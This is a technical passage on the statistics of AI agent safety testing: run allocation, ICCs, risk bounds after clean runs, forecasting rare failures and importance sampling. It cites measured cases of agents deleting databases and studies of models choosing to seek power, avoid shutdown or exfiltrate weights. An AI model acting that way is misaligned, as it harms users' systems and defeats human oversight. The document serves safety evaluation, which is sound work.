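| 1 | 118 | 118 | 118 |
| 5 | 114 | 570 | 317 |
| 10 | 109 | 1,090 | 389 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 417 |
| 50 | 80 | 4,000 | 370 |
| 100 | 60 | 6,000 | 288 |

Any K between 10 and 50 provides at least 89% as much information as the best K, so a rough guess at the ICC is good enough for planning.

If new scenarios cost nothing extra, for example because they come from a large log of past tasks, S is zero and the best K is 1. With the total number of runs fixed, W/(TK) doesn't change, and B/T is smallest when T is largest. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same result for prompts and responses. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to use 400 runs when B is five times W. Running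 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each. By the same formula, running 400 tasks once each would lower it by a further 47%.

Sometimes a tester has no more scenarios to add. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) considers this case for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, where differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance. Its plan used every available question, then added reworded prompts instead of exact repeats, which roughly halved the error. An agent tester could similarly vary file names or the wording of instructions, which would also test whether a safe result depends on such details.

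### Measured ICCs

Published ICCs for agents range from about 0.2 to above 0.9. *PHYSDESIGNBENCH* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports one near the top of that range, from three runs of Claude Sonnet 5.5 on each of 26 engineering design tasks. *ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) reports an ICC of 0.48 from a pilot that ran each of 40 office tasks 30 times. The only figure for damage among these comes from *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026), which ran nine models repeatedly on 20 business-software tasks and compared the databases before and after each run.

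| Test | Outcome | ICC | Best K at $200 per scenario and $2 per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysDesignBench, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Design score | 0.93 | 3 |
| GAIA Level 1, GPT-5 | Correct answer | 0.77 | 5 |
| 128 coding tasks, small agent | Task solved | 0.66 | 7 |
| ClawsBench pilot | Task score | 0.48 | 10 |
| GAIA Level 3, GPT-4o | Correct answer | 0.30 | 15 |
| Khurdi's business tasks, five models | Database damage | 0.21 | 19 |

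Khurdi warns against reading much into the gap between 0.21 and the 0.48 from ClawsBench, because an ICC for a graded score measures something different from an ICC for a yes-or-no event. The damage ICC also mixes differences between models with differences between tasks. It was 0.31 among the seven model-task combinations with any damage, and 0.12 in the set of models Khurdi used to develop the test.

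The GAIA figures come from Mustahsan and colleagues, who ran two models with web search 64 times on each question. They conclude that the ICC stabilizes after 8 to 16 runs per question on the easier levels and about 32 on the hardest. For GPT-4o on Level 1, their ICC estimate fell from 0.648 with two runs to 0.587 with eight and 0.561 with 64.

Most of this drift seems to come from estimating B as the variance of the questions' average scores, which also includes W/K of noise between runs. If the true ICC is 0.56, this method should give about 0.64 with two runs and 0.58 with eight, almost exactly what they found. A tester who subtracts W/K from the variance of the averages can estimate the ICC with fewer runs per scenario, if there are plenty of scenarios. The recommended 8 to 32 runs are therefore probably more than most testers need to estimate the ICC.

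In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) recommend about five runs, but for a different problem. They gave a coding agent four scientific tasks in 432 configurations, which varied the model, time limit and information provided, and ran each configuration five times. In 42% of cases, a configuration finished its task in some runs and not in others. Their ICC was 0.39 over all completed runs and 0.46 excluding runs that made no genuine attempt. It measures the share of variance between configurations on the same task, so it doesn't show how risk varies between scenarios.

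They then calculate the reliability of a configuration's average over n runs, meaning the share of its variance that reflects real differences between configurations:

reliability = n × ICC / [1 + (n − 1) × ICC]

Reaching the conventional threshold of 0.8 takes 6.2 runs with the lower ICC and 4.7 with the higher one. Individual tasks need between 4.1 and 54 runs. The task that needs 54 is an astronomy quiz on which nearly every configuration relied on the same weak specialist model, so the configurations differed little.

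### Why repeated clean runs barely help

When a test finds no destructive actions, repeated runs can be much weaker evidence of safety than they appear. Suppose a tester runs 100 scenarios 100 times each and sees no destructive actions. Applying the rule of three to the 10,000 runs gives an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the per-run risk. This bound would be correct if every scenario had the same risk. But suppose that 3% of deployment scenarios lead to a deletion every time. A random draw of 100 scenarios has a 4.8% chance of missing all of them, in which case all 10,000 runs will be clean. The test therefore can't exclude a per-run risk of almost 3%, about 100 times the rule-of-three bound.

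This is the worst case. A scenario with risk q gets through K runs with probability (1 − q)ᴷ, which is never more than 1 − q. A randomly drawn scenario therefore passes with probability at most 1 − p, however the risk is distributed, and T scenarios all pass with probability at most (1 − p)ᵀ. Without further assumptions, the 95% bound is

1 − 0.05^(1/T) ≈ 3/T

K does not appear in this formula, so running the 100 scenarios once each would have given the same bound.

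Repeated runs do tighten the bound if the tester can assume that dangerous scenarios only sometimes end in damage. The next table gives the bounds after 100 clean runs of 100 scenarios, assuming that every scenario is either safe or carries the risk in the left column.

| Risk in each dangerous scenario | Largest share of scenarios that could be dangerous | Bound on per-run risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.0% | 295 in 10,000 |
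| 50% | 3.0% | 148 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 3.0% | 30 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 4.7% | 4.7 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 31% | 3.1 in 10,000 |

A common compromise is to discount the runs by the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of an average:

design effect = 1 + (K − 1) × ICC

*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) applies this to repeated AI coding runs. The correction can be large. Mustahsan and colleagues report a margin of error of 8.7 points for GPT-4o's score on the 53 questions of GAIA Level 1, whereas treating all 3,392 runs as independent would give 1.4 points. In the example with 100 scenarios, an ICC of 0.2 gives a design effect of 20.8. The 10,000 runs then count as about 481 independent ones, and the bound becomes 62 in 10,000.

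That bound is roughly right for a rare event if the ICC is 0.2. But a test with no events can't provide an estimate of the ICC, because every scenario has the same result. The tester has to take a value from elsewhere, and an ICC for ordinary task success may be a poor guide to deletions. Assuming 0.2 means assuming that an agent that has caused damage in one run of a scenario will do so in about one in five other runs of it. If the damage always recurs, the ICC is 1 and the corrected bound goes back to 3/T.

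Khurdi's results give some support for a lower value. No combination of model and task caused damage in every run, and the highest rate was 12 runs out of 16. However, Khurdi calculates from the 60 combinations in the main test that up to 4.9% of such combinations could cause damage every time, so the 3% in the example remains possible. Khurdi also wrote the tasks to produce damage at intermediate rates. In real use, a scenario could go wrong nearly every time, for example if an innocently named script deletes a production table whenever the agent runs it.

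It therefore seems best to publish the 3/T bound first, followed by a design-effect bound and its assumed ICC. Strong claims are expensive under the 3/T bound. A bound of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 different scenarios, which would cost about $6 million at $200 per scenario plus $2 to run each one once. The earlier calculation put the cost at only $15,000 because it priced runs at $0.50 and ignored the cost of scenarios.

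T should also count only scenarios that the tester drew independently. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, standard errors that accounted for the shared passages were three times larger than those that ignored them. If a tester generates 100 scenarios from ten templates, then in the worst case each template is entirely safe or entirely dangerous, so T is 10 and the bound is about 26% instead of 3%.

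### When repetition is worth more

An operator who runs the same 50 workflows thousands of times needs to know how risky each one is and does not need to generalise to new scenarios. Only repeated runs can measure those individual risks. Developers also need per-scenario risks to check whether a fix has worked, and anyone extrapolating from the riskiest scenarios to a whole deployment needs them too.

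A single run can be very misleading about an individual scenario. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested a small OpenAI model with web search on 27 GAIA questions. The model answered 17 correctly in a single run, but after repeated runs the best estimate was that only six questions had a success rate above 90%. Khurdi found that, among combinations of model and task that did damage in the development set, a single run would have looked clean 80% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.6 did damage in 5 of 32 runs of a task that required a committee's approval before a change. At that rate, an evaluator would need 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing damage at least once.

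A scenario that fails one time in a hundred needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of failing at least once. Whether that many runs are worthwhile depends on how much it costs to add new scenarios instead. If new scenarios are free, running each one once finds the largest number of dangerous scenarios for a given number of runs. At $200 per scenario and $2 per run, about 115 runs per scenario is best. This finds roughly 32 times as many one-in-a-hundred scenarios per dollar as single runs do, and twice as many as the 20 runs that were best for estimating the average risk.

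All-of-k scores also require repetition. A tester with fewer than k runs of each scenario has to extrapolate with something like the beta-binomial model.

Repeated runs can also help in comparing two agents on the same scenarios, since some of the differences between scenarios affect both agents and cancel out. Miller considers a comparison on 198 questions in which the agents' success rates have a correlation of 0.5. With one run per question, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 12.9 percentage points, and with ten runs it can detect 6.8 points. (Miller's own figures are 13.2 and 7.5, because of an arithmetic slip in the variance of the differences.)

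### Screening first and repeating later

A two-stage test can combine the advantages of many scenarios and many runs. The tester first runs many scenarios once each and looks for destructive actions and near misses, such as a deletion command that a safeguard blocked or the use of a credential from an unrelated file. The tester then repeats the scenarios with near misses many times, along with a random sample of the others.

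The repeated scenarios are riskier than average, so pooling all the second-stage runs gives too high a rate. The tester can correct this by weighting each group by its share of the screened scenarios:

estimated risk = f × r₁ + (1 − f) × r₀

Here f is the share of screened scenarios with a near miss or a destructive action, r₁ is the destructive rate when the tester repeats those scenarios, and r₀ is the destructive rate when the tester repeats the random sample of the rest.

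For example, suppose a tester screens 5,000 scenarios and finds near misses in 100, or 2%. The tester runs each of those 100 another 50 times and gets 100 destructive runs out of 5,000, a rate of 2%. The tester also picks 200 of the other 4,900 scenarios at random and runs each 25 times, which produces one destructive run out of 5,000. Pooling these 10,000 runs gives a rate of about 1 in 100. Weighting each group's rate by its share of the scenarios gives about 6 in 10,000, which is 17 times lower. A third of the weighted estimate comes from the one destructive run in the random sample, so the estimate is still rough, but a tester who repeated only the near misses would have left that third out.

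The first-stage runs should not count towards r₁ or r₀. Suppose a scenario with a 1% risk enters the second stage because its first run happened to be destructive, and the next 19 runs are clean. Counting all 20 runs gives a rate of 5%, which is too high because the scenario was chosen for its destructive first run.

Testers can also decide which scenarios to repeat by how much their results vary, instead of looking for near misses. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, describes a two-step version of Neyman allocation, a classic method from survey sampling. The tester runs every question a few times, estimates the standard deviation of its results, and divides the remaining runs in proportion to these estimates. This works badly for rare damage if the tester applies it literally, because a scenario with no destructive runs in the first step has an estimated standard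 deviation of zero and gets no more runs. With ten initial runs, a scenario with a 1% risk per run would be dropped this way 90% of the time. Using the Jeffreys prior to estimate the standard deviation avoids this, since a scenario with ten clean runs would then get about 60% as many further runs as a scenario with one destructive run in ten.

Fully adaptive methods update the allocation after every run. Kher and colleagues' method models each prompt's success rate with a beta distribution, then runs the prompt whose next result should most reduce uncertainty about how many prompts exceed a given success rate. On two agent benchmarks, this took 43–44% fewer runs than cycling through all the prompts. Unlike ordinary confidence intervals, the Bayesian estimates remain valid even though earlier results determine which prompts are repeated.

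The savings would probably be smaller for rare destructive actions. Kher and colleagues found almost no benefit when they tested whether a model refused each of 100 harmful requests at least 95% of the time, because the model refused nearly all of them almost every time. Most scenarios in a destructive-action test would look equally safe. Showing that one scenario has a risk below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs, and nearly every scenario would need that many. The method also treats the set of prompts as fixed, so it doesn't improve the 3/T bound for new scenarios.

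Adaptive allocation may be more useful for the judge that reads the transcripts. A language model may score the same answer differently each time. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) describes a method that sends more repeat queries to the answers whose scores vary most. On two datasets, this method had a lower worst-case error than dividing the queries equally. A tester could use it to get more reliable verdicts on ambiguous transcripts, although repeat queries will not correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

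## Forecasting deployment risk from the riskiest scenarios in a test

Running each scenario many times lets testers estimate how likely it is to end in damage. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, by Jones and colleagues, uses such estimates to forecast failures that a test is too small to reveal. The method takes the ten riskiest queries in a test and assumes that the trend among them continues as the number of queries grows.

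### Fitting and extending the line

The tester first estimates, for each query, the probability p that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. For an agent, this is the per-scenario risk. The tester then converts each probability into a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with the risk, from −1.93 at a risk of 0.1% to −1.36 at 2% and 0.37 at 50%.

Next, the tester takes the ten highest scores and estimates how rare each one is. If the test has m queries, then about i/(m + 1) of all possible queries should score at least as high as the i-th highest. This share is the survival probability, S. (Jones and colleagues don't give their formula for it, but Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that this one matches their graph.) Ordinary least squares then gives the straight line

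log S = aψ + b

In a deployment of n queries, the riskiest should be about a one-in-n query. Setting S to 1/n gives its score:

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

and its risk is exp(−exp(−ψ)).

Suppose a tester measures the risk in each of 1,000 agent scenarios, and the ten highest values are 2%, 1%, 0.6%, 0.4%, 0.3%, 0.23%, 0.18%, 0.14%, 0.12% and 0.1%. The fitted line has a = −4.02 and b = −12.38.

| Scenarios in deployment | Forecast score of the riskiest | Forecast risk of the riskiest |
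|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1.36 | 2% |
| 10,000 | −0.79 | 11% |
| 100,000 | −0.21 | 29% |
| 1 million | 0.36 | 50% |

The tester has never seen a scenario with a risk above 2%, but should expect one with a risk of about 29% among 100,000.

### Three kinds of forecast

The table gives the worst-query risk, which is the highest p among the n queries in a deployment.

The line can also give the behaviour frequency, which is the share of queries whose p is above a chosen threshold. In the example, a threshold of 10% corresponds to a score of −0.83, and the line implies that about 1 scenario in 8,300 would be above it. About one in a million would have a risk above 50%. These figures help a developer who wants to know how many scenarios go wrong routinely rather than occasionally.

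The third forecast is the aggregate risk, the probability that at least one answer shows the behaviour when each of the n queries runs once:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This is the earlier formula for the probability of at least one destructive action, except that each query has its own risk. Jones and colleagues calculate it by simulation, drawing most of the n probabilities from the test results and the riskiest 1/m from the extended line.

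If the other 990 scenarios in the example are perfectly safe, the aggregate risk for 10,000 new scenarios is about 58%. The plain average of the measured risks gives 40% instead. That average is unbiased when the scenarios are a random sample, but most samples will understate the risk if a few very rare scenarios account for much of it. In the example, scenarios rarer than one in a thousand contribute about two thirds of the forecast average.

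### Why the line might be straight

Extreme-value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. One of its main results is that, for a wide range of distributions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of only three types of distribution after rescaling. One of them, the Gumbel distribution, has the survival function

S(x) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(x−μ)/β))

where μ sets its location and β its spread. For large x, this is almost exactly e^(−(x−μ)/β), so log S falls in a straight line as x rises. In plain terms, each equal step up in score makes a query rarer by the same factor. In the example, every 0.57 of score makes a scenario ten times rarer.

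The theory doesn't establish that these scores are of the Gumbel type. Jones and colleagues offer an analogy with the scaling laws of model training, in which the logarithm of a model's error falls steadily as the logarithm of the computation used rises. Trying more queries is a little like optimising for longer, so the highest score might rise steadily with log n. The analogy is a reason to try the method, but tests are needed to show whether it works.

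Even for distributions of the Gumbel type, the line can become straight only far into the tail. In a normal distribution, for example, one case in 100 is more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, one in 1,000 is more than 3.09 above, and one in 100,000 is more than 4.26 above. A straight line through the first two values would put the third at 4.62, which is too high.

### How accurate the forecasts were

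Jones and colleagues first tested their forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. A model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 substances. They measured how likely two Claude models, and the base models behind them, were to give a particular harmful answer. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries and forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Their baseline, the log-normal method, fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

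The table also includes a second set of tests, on misaligned actions. Log errors are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers: worst-query risk, average log error | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Harmful answers: share of worst-query risks underestimated | 34% | 72% |
| Harmful answers: behaviour frequency from 1,000 queries, average log error | 0.76 | 4.04 |
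| Harmful answers: aggregate risk from 1,000 queries, average log error | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions: worst-query risk, average log error | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions: behaviour frequency, average log error | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The average log error was 1.7, a factor of about 50, but 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If the two figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Because the probabilities were tiny, even these misses were small in absolute terms, with average errors below 0.02. Larger tests improved accuracy, and with 900 queries and a deployment of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

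The log-normal method was much worse at forecasting behaviour frequency than worst-query risk. Slightly underestimating the highest scores can make a dangerous query seem thousands of times rarer than it is. This supports fitting only the riskiest queries, since typical queries evidently contain little information about the riskiest ones.

To test forecasts of how likely a model is to choose a misaligned action, Jones and colleagues wrote 107 two-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and exfiltrating the model's weights or other important information. One question asked whether the model would resist or accept a temporary shutdown for updates. They put the questions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet under about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, for roles such as sales or medical assistant.

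The log error of 0.06 for the worst system prompt corresponds to an error of only about 15%, but many of the probabilities were already large, which left little room for error. In the harder cases, where no system prompt in the test made the misaligned choice more likely than not, the log error was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the log-normal method. When the researchers combined ten questions into one measure, neither method was clearly better. They also caution that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match its behaviour in open-ended work.

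None of the forecasts covered more than about a thousand times as many queries as the test, because checking a larger one would have required millions of queries. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), a review of such methods, also describes extrapolations as inherently difficult to evaluate. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation on the graph. That may be right, but their experiments can't confirm it.

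### The noise in ten points

One unusual scenario can change the forecast substantially. If the riskiest scenario in the example had a risk of 4% instead of 2%, the forecast for 100,000 scenarios would rise from 29% to 45%. At a risk of 1%, the forecast would fall to 20%.

Schwarzer and Niekum calculate the size of this noise when the true line is straight. For a test of 44 queries and a deployment of 891, the root-mean-square error is equivalent to misjudging the size of the deployment by a factor of about 25. The deployment is 20 times the size of the test, so the noise is about as large as the extrapolation. Some of this error is unavoidable, because the riskiest query in any one deployment depends partly on chance.

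With ten points, the usual formula for S also makes the forecast too high on average. In the same example, the average forecast would be right for a deployment 2.7 times larger than the real one. This bias may explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated the worst-query risk about two thirds of the time. Overestimating risk is safer than underestimating it, but an operator can't rely on the bias as a safety margin.

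Fitting more points would reduce the noise, and Schwarzer and Niekum use 50 points from tests of 250 in some experiments. However, a longer stretch of the curve is less likely to be straight. If the curve bends, the forecast will be too low when scores rise faster than the line and too high when they rise more slowly.

### Kinds of scenario that the test misses

A more serious error can occur when deployment includes rare, dangerous scenarios. Suppose that 1 scenario in 10,000 gives the agent a stray production credential and a 90% risk of deleting something. A random test of 1,000 scenarios has a 90% chance of including none of these, and in that case the ten highest scores all come from ordinary scenarios. A deployment of 100,000 scenarios would include about ten of the dangerous ones and lead to about nine deletions. The test and deployment scenarios come from the same distribution here,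 so random sampling alone doesn't prevent the error.

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, an earlier version of Schwarzer and Niekum's paper, describes over-prediction as typical and such missing kinds as the exception. The later version found under-prediction on real prompts. It used ChatGPT conversations marked as toxic in the WildChat collection to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

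The results probably differ from the original ones because of how varied the queries were. Jones and colleagues generated all the queries about a substance from a single instruction, so a small sample was likely to resemble the rest. Real prompts vary much more, and so does the work that people give agents.

The forecast can be even worse if test and deployment queries come from different distributions. Jones and colleagues did not study this case. They suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release, but acknowledge that attackers adapt and that users find new uses for better models. Schwarzer and Niekum tested such a mismatch in a game where a model must keep a password secret. When the test contained only the mildest type of attack and deployment contained the others, the squared forecast error rose from 3.1 to 13.8.

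Comparing the test with deployment overall may not reveal such a difference, because adding two dangerous scenarios to every 100,000 barely changes the average scenario even though it can determine the worst one.

### Training a model to be easier to forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small "test" and a large "deployment", measure the forecast's error, and train the model to reduce it. In the password game, this training cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a version of the training that kept the model closer to the original cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2.

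A model can become more predictable without becoming safer. In one run without a safeguard against raising risks, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5. The main version therefore blocks any direct training signal that would make a task riskier. Training against a risk score can also make the score a worse measure of risk. For example, a model might learn to leak the password later in its reply, after the part that the score covers. The researchers checked for this and found no leaks in longer replies.

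The researchers also applied the method to a simple agent that crosses a grid to reach a goal. About 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps, so a test of 96 layouts usually had none, while a deployment of 1,920 had about three. They scored the agent by how far its expected result over a whole episode fell short of the best possible one. Training for predictability cut the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of 14, but training the agent just to do better cut it by 15. With a further correction to the forecasts, the factors were 52 for predictability training and 26 for performance training. The method still worked when the researchers estimated each score from one to sixteen sampled episodes, which is closer to how a tester would have to measure a real agent.

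### Forecasts from measured risks

Most of the original tests used token probabilities, which give the probability of one fixed sentence in a single calculation. But a model can express the same dangerous information in many different sentences, just as an agent can delete a database with a shell command, a web request or a script. A forecast based on one exact command would miss the others.

Jones and colleagues ran a smaller check with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. They took 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries, or 500 where harmful answers were very rare, and counted those containing a key piece of information. The average log error for worst-query risk was 0.17, compared with 0.47 for assuming that deployment would be no worse than the test. This is encouraging, but with 100 answers the smallest measurable risk above zero is 1%, and the deployments had at most 10,000 queries.

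Angell and colleagues replace the fixed sentence with an estimate of the probability of any harmful answer. They then forecast the chance that the riskiest of n unseen queries has a risk above a threshold τ:

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

Here F(τ) is the share of test queries with a risk of τ or less. The forecasting method was tested on 309 harmful requests with 25 rewordings of each. Of these 7,725 queries, 30% served as the test and 70% as the deployment. The forecasts closely matched the results.

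This is an easier problem than the one the straight line is meant to solve. Although Angell and colleagues discuss extreme-value theory, their forecast uses only the risks they measured. If no test query has a risk above τ, the formula gives zero however large n is. In the example with 1,000 scenarios, it would give no chance of meeting a scenario with a risk above 2%. The deployment set was also only 2.3 times the size of the test set. If the researchers split the rewordings at random, as their description suggests, nearly every request had versions in both sets, so most of the "unseen" queries were new wordings of requests already in the test set.

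Rewording a request can change the risk, though. Llama-3.1-8B had about a 1 in 7 million chance of giving a harmful answer to one request, but about a 1 in 700 chance when the request was reworded with much the same meaning. Testers who forecast an agent's risk should therefore sample the ways users phrase a task as well as the tasks themselves.

### What a forecast of destructive actions would need

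For an agent, the tester needs the probability that a whole run ends in damage, through any sequence of actions. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) points out that estimating this probability for one scenario is a separate problem from forecasting across scenarios. Direct counting takes many runs, because a risk of 0.1% produces only about ten destructive runs in 10,000. Running each of the 1,000 scenarios in the example 10,000 times would take 10 million runs. Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on queries that are unlikely to reach the top ten, and using sampling methods that make rare outcomes more common.

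If the tester runs each scenario too few times, many scenarios will have no destructive runs and therefore no usable score. The remaining estimates can mislead because the highest ones are partly high by chance. Suppose all 1,000 scenarios have a risk of exactly 0.1%, and the tester runs each one 1,000 times. The ten highest estimates will typically all be 0.4% or more, and a tester who extends a line through them will forecast dangerous scenarios that don't exist. The tester can avoid this by estimating the risks of the chosen scenarios from fresh runs, as in two-stage screening.

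The judge's false flags cause a similar problem. A false-flag rate of 0.1% would make every safe scenario look as dangerous as the tenth-riskiest one in the example, so people would need to review the flagged runs before the tester fits a model.

The scenarios should include the permissions, tools and stray credentials of real projects, in roughly their real proportions. If the agent talks with a user during the run, the test also needs a simulated user, a requirement Angell and colleagues note for extending their method to longer conversations. The forecast also has to allow for repetition, because the aggregate-risk formula covers only one run of each query and a company may run the same workflow every day.

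The scores of some destructive scenarios may not fit a line. If an agent always runs the innocently named script from the earlier example, the scenario's risk is 1 and its score is infinite. The scores of safer scenarios would be little help in predicting it, so searching for such scripts would be more useful than forecasting.

A tester with 10,000 measured scenarios could check the method by fitting the line to a random 1,000 and forecasting the highest risk among the other 9,000. Repeating this with different random splits would show how noisy the forecast is and whether it tends to be too low. The check would not reveal a kind of scenario missing from all 10,000.

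## Sampling rare events more often and correcting for it

A tester who simply counts destructive runs needs about a million runs to measure a risk of 1 in 10,000 with a standard error of 10% of that risk, because almost every run is harmless. Testers can avoid most of those runs by making destructive actions more frequent and then correcting the estimate for the increase. Importance sampling does this by changing the agent, and multilevel splitting does it by starting extra runs from near misses.

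### Importance sampling

Let f(y) be the probability that the agent produces a particular run y in a given scenario, and let d(y) be 1 if that run is destructive and 0 if not. The per-scenario risk is the sum of f(y)d(y) over all possible runs. Now take a second distribution g, called the proposal, in which destructive runs are common. Multiplying and dividing by g(y) leaves the sum unchanged:

risk = Σ f(y) d(y) = Σ g(y) × [f(y)/g(y)] × d(y)

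The right-hand side is an average over runs drawn from the proposal g, so the tester can estimate it by drawing n runs from g, giving each destructive run a weight of f(y)/g(y), and dividing the sum of the weights by n. This estimate is correct on average as long as g can produce every destructive run that the agent can.

Suppose an agent deletes a live database in 10 of every 100,000 runs, 8 times by running an old cleanup script and 2 times by typing a delete command. A good proposal would be an altered agent that runs the script in 40% of runs and types the command in 10%. Both kinds of deletion are then 5,000 times as common, so each deletion has a weight of 1/5,000. If 500 of 1,000 runs end in a deletion, the estimate is (500 × 1/5,000) / 1,000, or 10 in 100,000. The tester needs to know how probable each observed run was under the two agents, but doesn't need to know the risk beforehand.

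Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance of the estimate into two parts:

variance = (risk²/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

Here r is the share of the proposal's runs that are destructive, and D measures how unevenly the proposal increases the frequency of different kinds of destructive run. D is zero if the proposal makes every kind more common by the same factor. The table compares direct sampling with the proposal above and with a lopsided one that nearly always deletes by typing the command.

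| Sampling | Deletes by script | Deletes by command | (1 − r)/r | D/r | Runs for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.008% | 0.002% | 9,999 | 0 | 1 million |
| Even proposal | 40% | 10% | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| Lopsided proposal | 0.01% | 50% | 1 | 6,398 | 640,000 |

Both proposals produce the same number of deletions, but the even one cuts the variance by a factor of 10,000, while the lopsided one is hardly better than direct sampling.

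### Why a bad proposal gives no warning

A tester who used the lopsided proposal would probably not notice the problem. In 1,000 runs, the altered agent has a 90% chance of never running the script. If so, all of the roughly 500 deletions come from typed commands, each with a weight of 1/25,000, and the estimate is about 2 in 100,000, a fifth of the true risk. The estimate would also look very precise, with the usual 95% interval running from about 1.9 to 2.1 in 100,000.

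If the script runs once, that deletion has a weight of 0.8, as much as 20,000 of the other deletions combined, and the estimate jumps to about 82 in 100,000. The method is right on average only because an occasional huge overestimate balances many underestimates. If the proposal can never run the script, there are no overestimates, and the estimate stays at about 2 in 100,000 no matter how many runs the tester does.

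A common check is the effective sample size, the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. It is about 500 here when the script never runs, which seems excellent. Yang and colleagues warn that this measure can be high even when the proposal misses whole groups of failures, because it uses only the runs that occurred. Drawing a tenth of the runs from the unaltered agent, and counting them as part of the proposal, would cap every weight at 10 and keep every kind of deletion possible, but it would not make an overlooked kind much easier to find.

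Long runs make the weights less stable. The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of every token the agent writes and every response from the environment. The environment behaves the same way for both agents, so its probabilities cancel out, and the weight is the product of the token ratios. If the altered agent gave each token of a 1,000-token run 1% less probability than the original did, the weight of that run would be about 23,000.

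Importance sampling also doesn't correct for a judge's false flags. Under the even proposal, half of the runs are harmless, and each of these has a weight of about 2. If the judge wrongly flags one in 1,000 of them, the estimate rises by about 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the true risk. These errors are easy to find because reviewers can start with the flags that have the largest weights.

### Tests on language models

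Wu and Hilton introduced low probability estimation for language models, which means estimating how often a model's output has some yes-or-no property, given an exactly specified distribution of inputs, when the property is too rare for random sampling to find. In their experiments, the model always chose its highest-scoring token, so all the randomness came from the inputs. They fed eight kinds of random text, such as Python fragments and Spanish words, to three tiny models with one, two or four layers, and estimated how often a particular token would come next. They established the true probabilities, which lay between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, using about 4.3 billion samples for each model and kind of text. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

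Wu and Hilton tried two forms of importance sampling. One sampled input tokens more often if they tended to push the model towards the rare output, treating each position separately. The other took a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time, so it could find tokens that mattered only in combination. They also tried two methods that fitted a distribution to measurements taken inside the model on ordinary inputs, then extrapolated to the rare output. Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation. Treating positions separately worked better on the smaller models, and the random walk worked better on the larger ones.

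They remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling depends on finding examples of the event. They give the example of SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into a string of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, but we can easily estimate the probability of that output by treating the function as random.

Angell and colleagues keep the request fixed and estimate how often the model's own randomness leads to a harmful answer, which is closer to per-scenario risk. They sample from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more readily, blended with the original to keep the weights stable. They choose the settings using a tenth of the requests and use the same altered copy for all of them. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling for similar accuracy, and 500 samples were enough to estimate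 probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. At that probability, 500 direct samples would have a 95% chance of including no harmful answers.

The evidence is weaker for rarer harmful answers. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 direct samples per request. When the probability of a harmful answer is 1 in 10,000, that many samples contain one on average, so they are too few to confirm an estimate of 1 in a million.

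Angell and colleagues also used this method to measure the effect of neutral rewording, which can change the risk by orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Llama-3.1-8B had a 1 in 8 million chance of answering harmfully, but a 28% chance with the riskiest of 25 versions. A typical rewording would change the risk less. Some of the low estimates may also be too low. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate was exactly zero for one request and 14% for a rewording of it. The zero most likely means that the altered copy happened to produce no harmful answers.

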